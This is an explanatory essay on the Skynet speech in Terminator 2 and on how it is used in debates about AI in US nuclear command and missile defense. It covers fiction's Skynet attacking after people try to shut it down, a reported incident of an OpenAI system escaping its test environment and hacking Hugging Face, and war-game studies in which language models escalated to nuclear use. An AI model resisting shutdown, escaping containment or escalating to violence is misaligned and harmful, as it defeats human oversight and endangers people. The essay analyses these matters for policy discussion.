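# The Skynet speech in Terminator 2: what it says and how it is used in arguments about AI

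## What the speech says and where it came from

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) is a science fiction film directed by James Cameron, who wrote it with William Wisher. It is the sequel to Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and was the highest-grossing film of its year worldwide. About halfway through, one character spends a little over a minute telling two others how a US military computer called Skynet will come to start a nuclear war. People still quote this speech in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), and they often misquote it.

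The story takes place in 1995, but the events that set it off happen in 2029, when the survivors of that war are fighting Skynet's machines. Skynet has sent a robot assassin back in time to kill John Connor, a boy in foster care who will grow up to lead the human side. To protect him, the humans have sent back a Terminator (Arnold Schwarzenegger), an older model of robot that they have reprogrammed. John's mother Sarah (Linda Hamilton) learned of the coming war in the first film, and her violent efforts to prevent it have put her in a psychiatric hospital. John and the Terminator get her out, and the three go on the run. When they stop, John watches two children pretend to shoot each other and asks the Terminator whether people are going to make it. "It's in your nature to destroy yourselves," it replies. Sarah asks the Terminator how Skynet gets built and who is responsible.

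### The chain of events

The Terminator begins by naming Miles Dyson, director of special projects at Cyberdyne Systems, who will create a new type of microprocessor within a few months. In three years Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems. (Three years from 1995 is 1998, but by the Terminator's own dates the war has already happened by then.) Stealth bombers with Cyberdyne computers then fly without crews and with "a perfect operational record".

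That record is the only reason anyone in the scene gives for what follows. A domestic scene left out of the cinema version and restored in a longer cut makes the appeal plainer. In it, Dyson asks his wife to imagine an airliner whose pilot never tires, never makes mistakes and never turns up with a hangover.

Then the Skynet funding bill passes, almost certainly in Congress, though the Terminator doesn't mention it. The system goes online on August 4, 1997, and the next line matters most for nuclear policy: "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Strategic defense is the defense of a country against long-range nuclear missiles, and in 1991 American audiences knew the phrase from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's missile-defense programme. It is one part of nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state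 orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. The line describes the removal of what is now usually called a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a machine cannot take a given action until a person decides that it should. A few lines later Skynet has offensive missiles of its own, and the Terminator never explains how a defensive system came to have them.

Skynet then begins to learn "at a geometric rate", and it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29, 25 days after going online. This is the closest the speech comes to the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to improve AI would set off ever faster improvement. The resemblance is slight, since the Terminator describes Skynet learning but doesn't mention it redesigning itself.

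The Terminator says, "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," but doesn't specify who "they" are. Sarah guesses that Skynet fights back. The Terminator confirms this and says that Skynet launches its missiles at targets in Russia. John is puzzled because the Russians are supposed to be friends now. The Terminator explains that Skynet knows the Russian counterattack will eliminate its enemies in the United States. The plan relies on Russia to retaliate.

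The order of these steps matters when using the speech in an argument, because Skynet attacks after people try to switch it off, and the Terminator reports no hostile act or plan before that. He says that a bill passes and that human judgment is removed from the system, but he doesn't say who made these decisions, and the only person he names is an engineer.

Paul Brians, a professor of English at Washington State University who studied nuclear war in fiction, criticized the film in *Terminator vs. Terminator* (1995), an essay he had drafted in 1991. He complained that it relies on the old cliché of the one scientist whose removal saves the world. He thought it was worse that both films feed a myth that nuclear weapons have a mind of their own, which excuses the politicians who keep the weapons and the voters who elect them. His criticism of the plot is hard to dispute, since the heroes do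 try to save the world by destroying one laboratory's work. It is a little unfair to the speech, which mentions a vote and in which people choose to take humans out of the system.

There is little doubt about the wording. A transcription on a Russian Linux forum, in a thread called *Пересматривая классику* ("Revisiting the classics"), agrees with the film's subtitles on every step and differs only in small details, such as a "Because" at the start of the last answer.

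### The 1984 and 2003 versions

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier who has come from the future to protect Sarah, gives a much less detailed explanation. He says that new, powerful defense network computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". They got smart, and Skynet decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". Reese gives no dates and doesn't mention a bill, bombers, a period of learning or any attempt to unplug Skynet. In his account, Skynet concludes that all people are a threat, including those on its own side, and chooses extermination.

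In the 1984 film, Skynet passes judgment on humanity unprovoked, whereas in the 1991 film it reacts to an attempt to shut it down. Anyone who cites "the Terminator scenario" as a picture of an AI resisting shutdown should therefore cite the second film, since Reese's story includes no shutdown attempt. The films also differ on how Skynet gained power. Reese covers the handover with the single word "trusted", while the later speech describes it in stages, each of which might have looked sensible to the people approving it.

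*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) delays the war instead of preventing it, and changes Skynet into software developed within the military that spreads through the internet disguised as a virus. The developers use Skynet to remove the virus. When John looks for a central computer to destroy, he finds that there isn't one because the program is running on thousands of machines.

The idea of a defense computer that turns on its makers is older than the first Terminator film, released in 1984. Brians thought Cameron had borrowed it from *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about an American computer in charge of the nuclear arsenal. The writer Harlan Ellison saw his own work in it, including the story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", and according to Brians, Cameron acknowledged some debt under threat of a lawsuit. Brians also read Skynet as a version of SDI, but the dates make it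 doubtful that the first film's story began there. The script *Terminator* (Cameron, 1983) is marked "Fourth Draft" and dated April 20, four weeks after Reagan announced the programme, and the three earlier drafts were presumably older.

### What retellings get wrong

The most common mistakes are about the dates. The system goes online on August 4, then becomes self-aware and starts the war on August 29. The Terminator says it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time, but gives no time for any other event. A contributor to Movie Mistakes (2018) pointed out that this is 11:14 the previous evening in Los Angeles, yet the film seems to show the bombs falling there around midday. One reply was that the only evidence for midday is Sarah's nightmare, and that Skynet may have waited before it fired.

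The death toll of three billion comes from Sarah's narration at the start of the film, over a ruined Los Angeles in 2029, not from the speech. Cox (1997) quotes the passage in *Terminator 2*, an essay based on the published screenplay. In it, the camera settles on a burnt tricycle and a child's skull before the voice begins. The name "Judgment Day" comes from the same narration. Sarah repeats the number later, after Dyson has heard what his work will lead to. An essay on the film's apocalypse on the website Garden of Memory correctly distinguishes the narration from the Terminator's monologue.

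Others confuse the two films. *I Remember When Terminator Was Just a Movie* (Barsh, 2026) quotes Reese's lines from the 1984 film accurately but also attributes to that film four details from the sequel: the 1997 date, the strike on Russia, the three billion dead and Linda Hamilton doing pull-ups.

Red Hot Cyber's *James Cameron* (2025), a security site's article on the director's warnings about AI, opens with a worse version of the speech, because it appears in quotation marks and is credited to the film. This version has Skynet learning at an "exponential rate", puts everything into the future tense (it reads like a translation back into English) and leaves out the sentence about human decisions. That sentence is the most relevant one to the article, which is about the danger of AI with the destructive power of nuclear weapons.

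### What Cameron meant in 1991

Cameron and Wisher had about seven weeks in the spring of 1990 to write the script, because the production company, Carolco, had bought the rights and fixed a release date. In *The Tin Man Gets His Heart* (2021), an oral history from The Ringer, Wisher recalls a phone call telling him that the sequel was going ahead and that they were already behind schedule. Cameron recalls taking the script straight from the printer, late for a charter flight to Cannes, and handing it to Schwarzenegger on the plane.

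It is hard to say whether Cameron or Wisher wrote the speech. Wisher drafted the first half of the treatment, the prose outline that comes before a script, and Cameron drafted the second, and the speech comes almost exactly in the middle of the film. They agreed to keep the Terminator's lines short and let the audience infer the rest. That helps explain why the speech is a series of flat statements with most of the reasons left out, and perhaps also why it is so easy to quote.

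In a 1991 making-of book quoted by Brians, Cameron said he wanted people to think about nuclear war and hoped to "sugar-coat it with a big epic action thriller". Thirty years later he told The Ringer that the character of John grew out of a Sting song about hoping the Russians love their children too, and out of the thought that nuclear war is opposed to life itself. He added that the Terminator story ultimately "isn't about machines" but about the human tendency to become like them and learn to have no compassion, which is why the film's second robot dresses as a policeman.

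Cameron was also interested in fate. In *James Cameron Terminator 2*, an interview on screenwriting teacher Syd Field's website, he describes starting from the idea that everything has already been written. He then asked himself whether someone could take hold of a line of history, like a rope stretched between two points, pull it aside and cut it. The speech lays out a fixed sequence of events so that Sarah can look for the place to cut it, and she settles on Dyson.

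The script ended with an elderly Sarah in a sunny park in 2029, with children playing. Cameron dropped this scene after a test screening because it felt too sweet. *The Terminator FAQ v3.20* (Loepelmann, 2002) reproduces a television interview in which he remarked that "no movie is ever the movie of the script". The released film closes on a dark road instead. In his introduction to the published screenplay, Cameron explained that the struggle with technology, and with "our own violent demons", might have no end.

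These remarks contain little or nothing about AI as a danger in its own right. They mention technology, but the fear is of nuclear weapons and human nature.

### What he has said since

By 2023 Cameron was describing the films as a warning about AI. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that year. The entertainment site Fortress of Solitude later repeated the quote. In remarks quoted by the radio station 91.1 Hot FM, he has also imagined computers fighting a battle too quickly for people to step in and de-escalate.

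In 2024 James Cameron joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image-generating software. The A.V. Club noted the contrast with his warnings about AI with some amusement, since he had called the meeting of generative AI and computer graphics "the next wave". The two positions are compatible enough, because he wants to use AI to make films and his fear is about its use in weapons.

Cameron made his fullest recent statement in an August 2025 Rolling Stone interview, excerpted in GamesRadar's *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*. He said there was still a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if AI is joined to weapons systems, up to and including nuclear counterstrike. He argued that events in such a war would move so fast that only a superintelligence could keep up, though people might be smart enough to keep a human in the loop.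 A year later, an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in involved no weapons, but Fortune (2026) reported that July 22 had become known as "Skynet Day" and wrote that Cameron "did warn us".

The claim to have warned people in 1984 is partly fair. Reese's phrase "trusted to run it all" is a complaint about handing weapons to a computer. But Cameron calls the first *Terminator* a "science-fiction slasher film". When the sequel came out, Brians objected that the original wasn't properly against nuclear war, because it treated the war as inevitable.

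His reason for the handover has also changed. In 2025 he expected militaries to give decisions to machines because people are too slow. The speech doesn't give speed as a reason. In it, the funding bill passes after the bombers have flown perfectly.

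## Strategic defense in 1991: the programme and the law behind the phrase

Speed was the main reason to automate the real programme behind the phrase "strategic defense". President Reagan announced the programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on March 23, 1983. Until then the United States had relied almost entirely on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. Reagan wanted to find out whether a defense could destroy Soviet missiles in flight, so that the country would no longer "rely solely on offensive retaliation". Critics called the idea Star Wars.

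The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, planned several layers of defense so that later layers could catch what earlier ones missed (*Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture*, 1988).

| Phase of flight | Target | Weapons in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | The rocket, with its engines burning | Interceptors on satellites |
| Post-boost | The vehicle that releases the warheads and decoys | Interceptors on satellites |
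| Midcourse | Separate warheads coasting through space among decoys | Interceptors launched from the ground, perhaps with help from the satellites |
| Terminal | Warheads falling through the atmosphere | None at first; ground-based interceptors later |

The first interceptors would carry no nuclear warheads and would destroy their targets by hitting them. Lasers, particle beams and electromagnetic guns might follow. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization expected to lift several million kilograms into orbit, which would require a new type of launcher. The first stage was meant to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would work, and the organization didn't promise that it would stop every missile.

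When *Terminator 2* opened in July 1991, none of this was in service. By then, President George H. W. Bush had reduced the goal to protection against limited strikes. To the public, SDI was an expensive research project that politicians argued about every year.

### The real funding bills

The U.S. Congress funded SDI through the yearly defense bills, never through a bill of its own. Authorization acts set spending levels and conditions, and appropriations acts provided the money. In the authorization act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989, section 221 set SDI's funding level for the first year, and section 226 barred the deployment of an anti-ballistic missile system unless a law authorized it. Two years later, Public Law 101-189 (1989) set the level for fiscal 1990 and asked for a report on how the money was being divided.

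These votes could be bitter. In *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, recalls that Reagan vetoed the defense authorization bill in 1988 over provisions he thought would damage the programme. It urged Bush to threaten a veto too.

The Terminator says only that the Skynet bill passes. That poorly describes how Congress treated SDI, but it is a fair guess about who would decide on human control. Congress did take up that question in a funding bill, and it decided against removing human control.

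### A few minutes to act

The boost phase is the best time to destroy a missile. The burning engines are easy to see, and the rocket still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit removes the lot. But for the long-range missiles of the 1980s it lasted only about three to five minutes. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's plan, a good deal had to happen in that time:

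1. Satellites in high orbit detect the launches and start to track each missile.
2. They send the number of missiles, their types and their launch points to a command center, which judges the threat.
3. Someone with the authority to do so releases the weapons.
4. Computers on the orbiting platforms, called "battle managers", select targets.
5. Each platform points its own sensors at a rocket, works out the range and fires.
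6. The interceptor reaches the rocket before the engines burn out.

Better computers can shorten most of these steps, but they can't shorten the third by much. Suppose the engines burn for four minutes, detection takes one and the interceptor needs two to arrive. That leaves one minute for everything else, including a person's decision about whether a nuclear war has started. The post-boost phase gives a little more time, but the vehicle is already releasing warheads, and each one released before the vehicle is hit is a separate target for the next layer.

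The organization's answer was to have commanders decide whether and how to use the system, and computers carry out their orders. It promised "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" from centers in the United States. But in the same report, it listed the link between people and the system's "many automatic capabilities" as an issue it still had to work on with the future operators. The plan kept a person in charge of the battle as a whole, but it is hard to see how that person could have checked the choice of individual targets.

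### Could anyone trust the software?

Critics doubted that the computers could do what the programme required. The best known was David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985. He argued that nobody could ever trust the battle-management software, because nobody could test it under the conditions of a real attack. It would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to be unpredictable.

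Supporters replied that the critics had the wrong design in mind. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* says critics imagined a single huge program in a command center on the ground. In its account, many small computers would share the job, some on satellites and some in command centers, each with its own separate software. A failure in one would then be much less likely to bring down the rest, and the system could use several means of communication in case one was lost.

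The 1988 plan supports this description, since it put a battle manager on every part of the system. But dividing up the software answers only part of the objection. The small programs still have to work together under attack, and no one can test that under a real Soviet attack beforehand. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization intended to rely heavily on simulation, which is useful only to the extent that its designers correctly guess what the enemy will do.

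Congress's auditors considered battle management a serious but perhaps soluble problem. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*, published in February 1992, says it is essential to resolve the technical challenges and warns that the software would need highly sophisticated engineering. So whether the problem could be solved was still an open question when the film came out in 1991.

A system with no single point of failure also can't be shut down from a single place, which is another drawback of decentralization that neither side seems to have dwelt on. John Connor can't shut Skynet down in *Terminator 3* for this reason.

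### What section 224 forbids

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which funded SDI, became law on December 4, 1987, more than three and a half years before the film's release. Section 224, headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making", prohibits federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of command and control systems that would let strategic defenses open fire on a target without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The ban covers defenses against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase.

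This is nearly the opposite of the Terminator's line about human decisions. There is no sign that Cameron or Wisher knew of it.

The ban applies to planning and development, so an agency can't build a fully automatic system and promise to leave that mode switched off. The word "affirmative" means that a person has to approve the firing, so a design in which the computer fires unless someone stops it in time would presumably break the law.

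In other ways section 224 is loose. It does not cover the midcourse or terminal phases. Congress gave no reason in the text, but the most likely one is that the boost phase allows the least time and so creates the strongest temptation to automate. The section also leaves the "appropriate level of authority" undefined, so it could mean the president or an officer on duty. It sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the person to have any information beyond what the computers supply.

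The verb "initiate" is even more open to interpretation, because one human decision could start the firing and the computers might then choose hundreds of targets. It is unclear whether that decision could be made before any missile had been launched, for example during a crisis. An agency that wanted a nearly automatic defense would probably argue that it could. Its opponents would reply that approval in advance is not a decision to fire at anything.

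Section 224 also could not bind a later Congress. The film's Skynet Funding Bill would be an ordinary act of Congress, and one sentence in it could repeal the ban. Under the real law, the film's handover would be illegal unless Congress voted again to allow it, and in the film Congress passes the funding bill.

### Is it still the law?

Section 224 of the 1987 act is probably still law. A government compilation of the act, produced in February 2025, prints the section in full, while it marks section 222 as repealed. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* provides slightly less direct evidence. Its editors record no repeal of section 224, although they mark about a dozen other missile-defense provisions as repealed in December 2024. (One of those is also numbered 224, but it comes from a 2002 act and concerns information about flight tests.) The editors summarize the 1987 section in the past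 tense, as something that "prohibited" automatic fire, which could suggest that it is no longer in force, but their wording has no power to repeal it.

The question has become practical again because of Golden Dome, the missile-defense programme that President Trump began by executive order in January 2025. A month earlier, Congress had written a more modest policy into the U.S. Code. That policy called for layered defenses but relied on nuclear deterrence against the larger and more sophisticated arsenals of near-peer powers, in practice Russia and China. The space news site Payload reported that the defense bill for fiscal 2026 replaced this policy with a requirement for "a next-generation missile defense shield". The bill became law in December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities* describes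 the goal as defense against hypersonic, ballistic and cruise missiles.

Golden Dome includes interceptors in space, which raise the same timing problem as in the 1980s. Section 224 should apply to them when they attack ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, but it doesn't cover defense against cruise missiles. Although the section's heading names SDI, the ban covers "strategic defense" in general, so it didn't lapse when SDI ended.

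The 2025 act also added a rule that at first appears broader than section 224. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities*, only federal officers, federal employees and members of the armed forces may decide to engage in "kinetic" missile defense, which destroys threats by physically intercepting them. The rule covers targeting, launch authorization and engagement in any phase of flight. Read literally, it bars a computer from making the decision.

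Congress probably didn't mean that. The rest of the provision is about keeping interception out of private hands, and Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reads it as a rebuff to SpaceX and other defense technology companies. The provision doesn't mention automation. A lawyer could argue, much as under section 224, that an officer who switches on an automatic mode has made the decision.

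The published summaries of the 2025 act and of its successor mention no change to section 224. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) covers the version of the next defense bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved by 44 votes to 12. The committee wanted an independent estimate of the space-based interceptors' cost and evidence of a successful flight test before the Pentagon awards a production contract. The summary lists no conditions about who decides to fire. If the Pentagon wants looser rules, its request may appear in the annual Golden Dome reports, which must include any new legal authorities it seeks.

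Some advocates of human control would regulate missile defense less strictly than Congress did in 1987. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, and warns that with less time the operator would become a rubber stamp. But it exempts "time-critical defensive systems", which would very likely include boost-phase interceptors. Section 224 requires a human decision in that case but sets no minimum time for it, so neither rule guarantees the operator time to think.

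### Shooting missiles down and launching them

Taken literally, the Terminator's line is about shooting missiles down, but the deaths in the film come from launching them. Section 224 covers only missile defense, and current policy on launches rests on other rules.

The difference matters because a nuclear missile fired in error could destroy a city, and no one can call it back. An SDI interceptor couldn't do that, but one fired in error might destroy a satellite launcher or a test missile. That would still be dangerous, particularly if the other side took it for the start of an attack.

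Delay also has different consequences for interception and retaliation. A person who takes too long over an interception loses the chance to stop the warheads, whereas a president who takes too long over retaliation may lose some of the country's missiles but will still have those on submarines at sea an hour later. A reasonable person can therefore support automatic interception, at least in the last seconds before impact, and reject automatic nuclear launch. Anyone who quotes the speech against a system like Golden Dome has to explain how a computer given control of interception would come to control nuclear launch.

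The plans for SDI suggest one way a defensive computer system could contribute to a nuclear launch, though less directly than in the film. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization wanted the defense to exchange intelligence with the offensive nuclear forces. Both would receive warnings from the same satellites, and the commander of the defense would help select the offensive response. The battle-management computers had no authority to launch nuclear missiles under this plan. But if they misidentified something harmless as an attack, the error could reach the people deciding whether to launch, who would have only minutes to find it.

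## How Skynet is invoked in the debate on AI in nuclear command

People who write about nuclear weapons often use Skynet as shorthand for a computer that starts a nuclear war. They often mention it alongside the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and the military computer in *WarGames* (1983). None of the main texts in the debate since 2019 quotes the speech.

### A proposal to automate retaliation

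The debate flared up in August 2019 on the defense policy website War on the Rocks. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. If an enemy believed it could destroy the command system before the president gave an order, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

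They considered four ways to deal with the time pressure on the United States. It could build forces that would survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or put its enemies under the same pressure until they agreed to negotiate. The fourth option was to use AI. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

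Lowther and McGiffin expected readers to think of Skynet, and replied that the "prophetic imagery" of such films was quickly becoming reality. This is an odd defense, since the films depict a catastrophe. A better defense would have been that their system lacks most of what makes Skynet frightening. They thought a machine that learns would be hard to build for nuclear war because it would have nothing to practice on, and that a narrow system choosing from a list of responses was more realistic. They also said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond to an attack, not this particular remedy. But their proposal resembles the speech in that no person decides at the moment of attack.

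### The replies

Two weeks later, Field (2019) responded to Lowther and McGiffin in *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He compared their idea to the doomsday machine and to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He didn't mention Skynet, but readers brought it up repeatedly in the comments. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told him that speed matters less than Lowther and McGiffin thought, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack doesn't have to respond within minutes.

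*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) uses the name only in its title. O'Brien denied that Russia's new weapons had changed much. He pointed out that a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives the president more time, and that Russia's nuclear torpedo can't reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but they could do that in the Cold War too. If he is right, the problem that the proposal addresses has barely grown.

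O'Brien also doubted that a computer could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but a Go player can always see the board, while in a war the enemy feeds false information to sensors and then destroys them. O'Brien wanted AI to aid decisions and people to make them. He suggested cheaper remedies for the danger of a surprise attack on Washington, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

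At the end of 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published its own reply, *Bad Idea*, which calls the Skynet plot "a tired trope" but treats it as a lasting parable about technology. Part of its case against the proposal is now dated. It cites the troubles of self-driving cars as evidence that AI can't be trusted with harder tasks, but by 2026 Jordan Schneider, the host of the ChinaTalk podcast, was saying he would always choose a driverless Waymo over an average human driver. CSIS is more persuasive when it asks how confident a machine would have to be before anyone let it act on a nuclear warning, since neither 95 nor 99 percent sounds like enough.

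Michael Klare, a writer on military affairs, made the fullest use of the film. In *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, Klare (2020) wrote that no American plan resembled Skynet, but he worried that the Pentagon was assembling the parts of a highly automated system. In that system, people would keep the final authority to launch, while machines would judge the enemy's intentions and narrow down the responses. He expected the military to automate command of its conventional forces first and then connect that system to the nuclear one. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the US military, had confirmed that the two were "intertwined".

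Klare refers to Skynet as it appears in the 1984 film. The 1991 speech would have fit his argument better, because in it automation spreads from conventional bombers to strategic defense, which is close to the sequence he feared.

The most careful of these texts, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), does not mention the film, Skynet or any other film computer. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was running the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when Lowther and McGiffin published their proposal, and he publicly rejected it then. Six years later he argued that banning machines from launching nuclear weapons is the easier part. He was more concerned about AI in intelligence analysis, surveillance and conventional weapons, where its errors could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing that AI was involved.

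*Terminator 2* comes up only in passing in ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Nukes and AI*. To show that the subject is old, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, recalls Linda Hamilton gripping a fence while Los Angeles burns. That scene is Sarah's nightmare, not the Skynet speech. Vaddi later jokes about "the Skynet conversation we really want to have" while discussing how much authority a president might delegate to autonomous weapons after ordering a nuclear strike.

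### Perimeter, the real "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin took their title from the nickname of Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter was their insurance, and published accounts broadly agree on how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activated it.
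2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it detected an explosion and couldn't reach the leaders, it passed the authority to launch to officers who did not normally have it.

In Field's account, three officers in a deep bunker would then launch small rockets that would fly across the country and transmit the launch order to the remaining missiles. CSIS stresses that Perimeter could not launch anything itself. Some writers still call it automatic, partly because everything after the officers' decision would happen very fast.

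A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it. According to Klare, Russian media report that it now uses some form of AI, but these reports don't establish what the AI does. If the AI only helps to interpret sensor data, the officers' role might not have changed.

Perimeter is a poor match for Skynet because it is designed only to retaliate after a nuclear explosion, and people have to complete the launch. The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed was more automatic. It would assess an incoming attack and choose the response itself, possibly before anything had exploded.

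Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that Russia has Perimeter, its automated retaliation system, because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order. He thinks the American military does trust its people, so it would gain little from copying the system. If he is right, confidence in machines was a lesser reason for building the main real example of automated retaliation.

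### Promises and bills

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a promise in 2021, Pentagon officials found it strange that anyone would need one.

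In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and includes no means of checking whether either side complies. Vaddi, who had worked on it, described it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement. The Trump administration has kept the American policy, and a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2026 that no change was under consideration.

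A later administration could drop a policy without asking Congress, so some members want a law. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act in 2023, but it did not become law. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 2026. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would also restrict autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Her office argues in its *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI, an argument that would apply even if machines became better judges than generals.

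Slotkin's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the public record shows no later action on it as a separate bill. But on June 10 the committee approved a similar ban as part of its annual defense bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the wording came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

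The House version contains much less on military AI and leaves more to the Pentagon. By October 15 the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The launch ban was not law at that point, and the two chambers still had to agree on a text. If the ban survives, it will set roughly the same rule for launching missiles that section 224 set for shooting some of them down.

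### What the military wants from AI

None of these bills would keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and the officers in charge want a good deal of it there. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a panel on which Air Force and Space Force officers said they hoped AI would sort the mass of sensor data, find the fastest and safest route for a launch order, predict equipment failures and help defend the network against hackers. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had said he wanted to give a president options within minutes instead of a couple of hours.

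McGuire expects AI to improve early warning too, and thinks it "profoundly wrong" to demand that the military keep AI out of the system. This position has a reasonable safety case, because the president has more time to think if software detects an attack sooner or correctly identifies a false alarm.

The officers all promised that a person would make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Cotton added that his headquarters had no computer like the one in *WarGames*. But one of them, Major General Ty Neuman, said the human in the loop should be there to make sure the data is right, which is a fairly small role. He had also said that AI must choose the route for messages because an operator couldn't tell which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. A person who can't judge the routes may find it just as hard to judge the data that arrives by them.

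### Language models in simulated crises

If AI is going to suggest options, it matters what it would suggest. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set three language models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two fictional powers, which Payne based loosely on those of the early Cold War.

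On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for limited strikes on military targets. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, at least for GPT-5.2, which used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. (The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the two effects.)

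Only three moves resulted in all-out nuclear war, and a model had chosen it in just one of them. The other two came from a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the published totals count these accidents as the models' own behavior. Payne explains the accidents in his text, but the objection to the totals is fair.

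The rules are a bigger problem, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that used nuclear weapons may just have been playing well. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a different game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with no menu of moves and, at first, no fixed goals. Their AI players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

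In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) joke that headlines about Payne's work offered readers "a little Skynet fear with their morning coffee". They think games like Payne's reveal something about language models but little about how people would behave. They suspect that the models' failure to de-escalate comes from their training text, because strategists have written far more about threats than about accepting defeat.

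Payne's 21 games can't settle the matter, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used. The games also don't resemble the speech, because nobody tried to switch a model off. But his results are a good reason to test any system that would advise a president, and to do so under a deadline like the one a president would face.

### A person who only approves

Suppose a warning system reports an attack, and another program ranks three responses. The president has six minutes to choose and picks the top-ranked one. A person has made the decision, as the 2022 policy and the Senate bill require, but has based it almost entirely on what the machines supplied.

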